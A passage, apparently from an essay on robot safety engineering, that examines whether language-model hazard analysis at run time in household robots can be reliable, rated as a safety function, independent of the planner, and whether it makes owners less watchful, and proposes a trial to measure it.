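Siddique also argues that reading a model's list can make engineers worse at their job. They tend to spend their time checking what is on the list, and may doubt themselves when they think of something that isn't. He draws on research into how people use automated systems, but his estimate that checking takes up 60 to 70 per cent of their effort isn't a measurement from safety engineering. His remedies are still sensible. The engineers can finish their own list before asking the model what is missing, or they and the model can work separately and combine the results. If the engineers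 find 70 per cent of the hazards and the model independently finds half, together they should find 85 per cent.

A manufacturer could work this way while designing a robot. But at run time, only the owner is available to add to the model's list, and the owner usually sees a question rather than the list. If the robot asks a parent how old her daughter is, she may reasonably assume that it has already considered allergies.

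### Could the analysis count as a safety function?

A safety function stops the palletising robot when its gate opens. Engineers can specify exactly what this function must do and estimate how often it will fail, and the gate switch plays no part in deciding how the robot stacks cartons. Run-time hazard analysis is harder to specify, its failure rate is harder to estimate, and it is harder to separate from the system that decides what the robot does.

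Run-time hazard analysis must detect dangerous instructions. An engineer testing it needs to know which instructions are dangerous, but if anyone had a complete list, the manufacturer could have analysed those instructions in advance.

The reliability that industry expects is also far beyond what current tests can show. At performance level *d*, which the palletising cell's gate needed, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Suppose a household robot receives one dangerous instruction in every 100 hours of use. If every missed instruction counts as a dangerous failure, the analysis could miss no more than one in 10,000 to reach the same level. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 dangerous test instructions without a miss, 300 times as many as in SafeGate's benchmark.

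Independence matters because engineers often combine two imperfect checks to make a better one. If two models each miss 3 per cent of dangerous instructions, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same instruction only 9 times in 10,000. If the second model misses half of the instructions the first one misses, the figure rises to 150. Having a model check its own work is weaker still. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a 2026 paper on self-validating hazard analysis, applies STPA to the analysis system itself, which may expose faults in its procedure. But if the model has not learned that whole grapes can choke a toddler, having it check again is unlikely to help.

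Parts of a run-time system could still qualify as rated safety functions. A thermometer in the gripper and a simple circuit that keeps the gripper closed above a certain temperature have a defined input and output, and engineers can test both. Engineers could also check that SafeGate's rules and monitor, which are fixed programs, follow their specification. But these programs depend on a language model or a camera to detect that a cup is hot or a child is near, and if that information is wrong, they can fail even when they follow their specification. A manufacturer could therefore claim a rated safety function for the temperature limit, but would have to describe the search for other hazards as an extra precaution with unknown reliability.

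### Better than no analysis?

A supporter of run-time analysis could reply that it should be compared with having no check, which is the usual alternative, rather than with the factory standard. Even a check that caught half of the dangerous instructions would prevent many accidents.

This is persuasive if everything else stays the same. A robot that will take open instructions anyway should have the check, and the results for SafeGate suggest that people can tolerate living with it. But the check may change how closely people watch the robot. Suppose that owners of an unchecked robot stop 60 of every 100 dangerous actions, which leaves 40. With a check that catches 80, they relax and stop only a tenth of the remaining 20, which leaves 18, less than half as many as before. If the check catches only 50, the same relaxed owners stop 5 of the other 50, and 45 get through, which is more than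 with no check.

Without run-time analysis, the manufacturer might have sold a robot limited to a dozen chores that its engineers had analysed in advance. If the firm offers a robot that takes open instructions only because it can analyse them at run time, the fair comparison is with the limited robot. Showing that the open robot is safer than one without the analysis proves little. The comparison has to count the open robot's extra usefulness as well as any extra injuries.

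A trial could settle much of this. Burns nurses, parents and carers who had never seen the robot's templates would choose hazards and set them up in mock homes, using dummies in place of children. Injury records like those used for the ASIMOV tests could supply the most common kinds of accident, and the carers could add unusual ones. The researchers would give the same instructions to a robot that runs the hazard analysis, a robot that doesn't, and a robot limited to approved chores. They would also show each scene to a human safety analyst, who would have the same few seconds to decide.

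Researchers comparing run-time hazard analyses would need to count the dangers each one missed, the harmless requests it refused, and the new dangers it created by stopping the robot at a bad moment. Three hundred dangerous cases without a miss would support a claim that an analysis misses fewer than 1 per cent of similar cases. Running the planner and the checking model separately on the same cases would show how often they make the same mistake. Only a longer trial with real families could show whether owners stop watching the robot, and whether in the third month they answer its questions carefully or just say yes.
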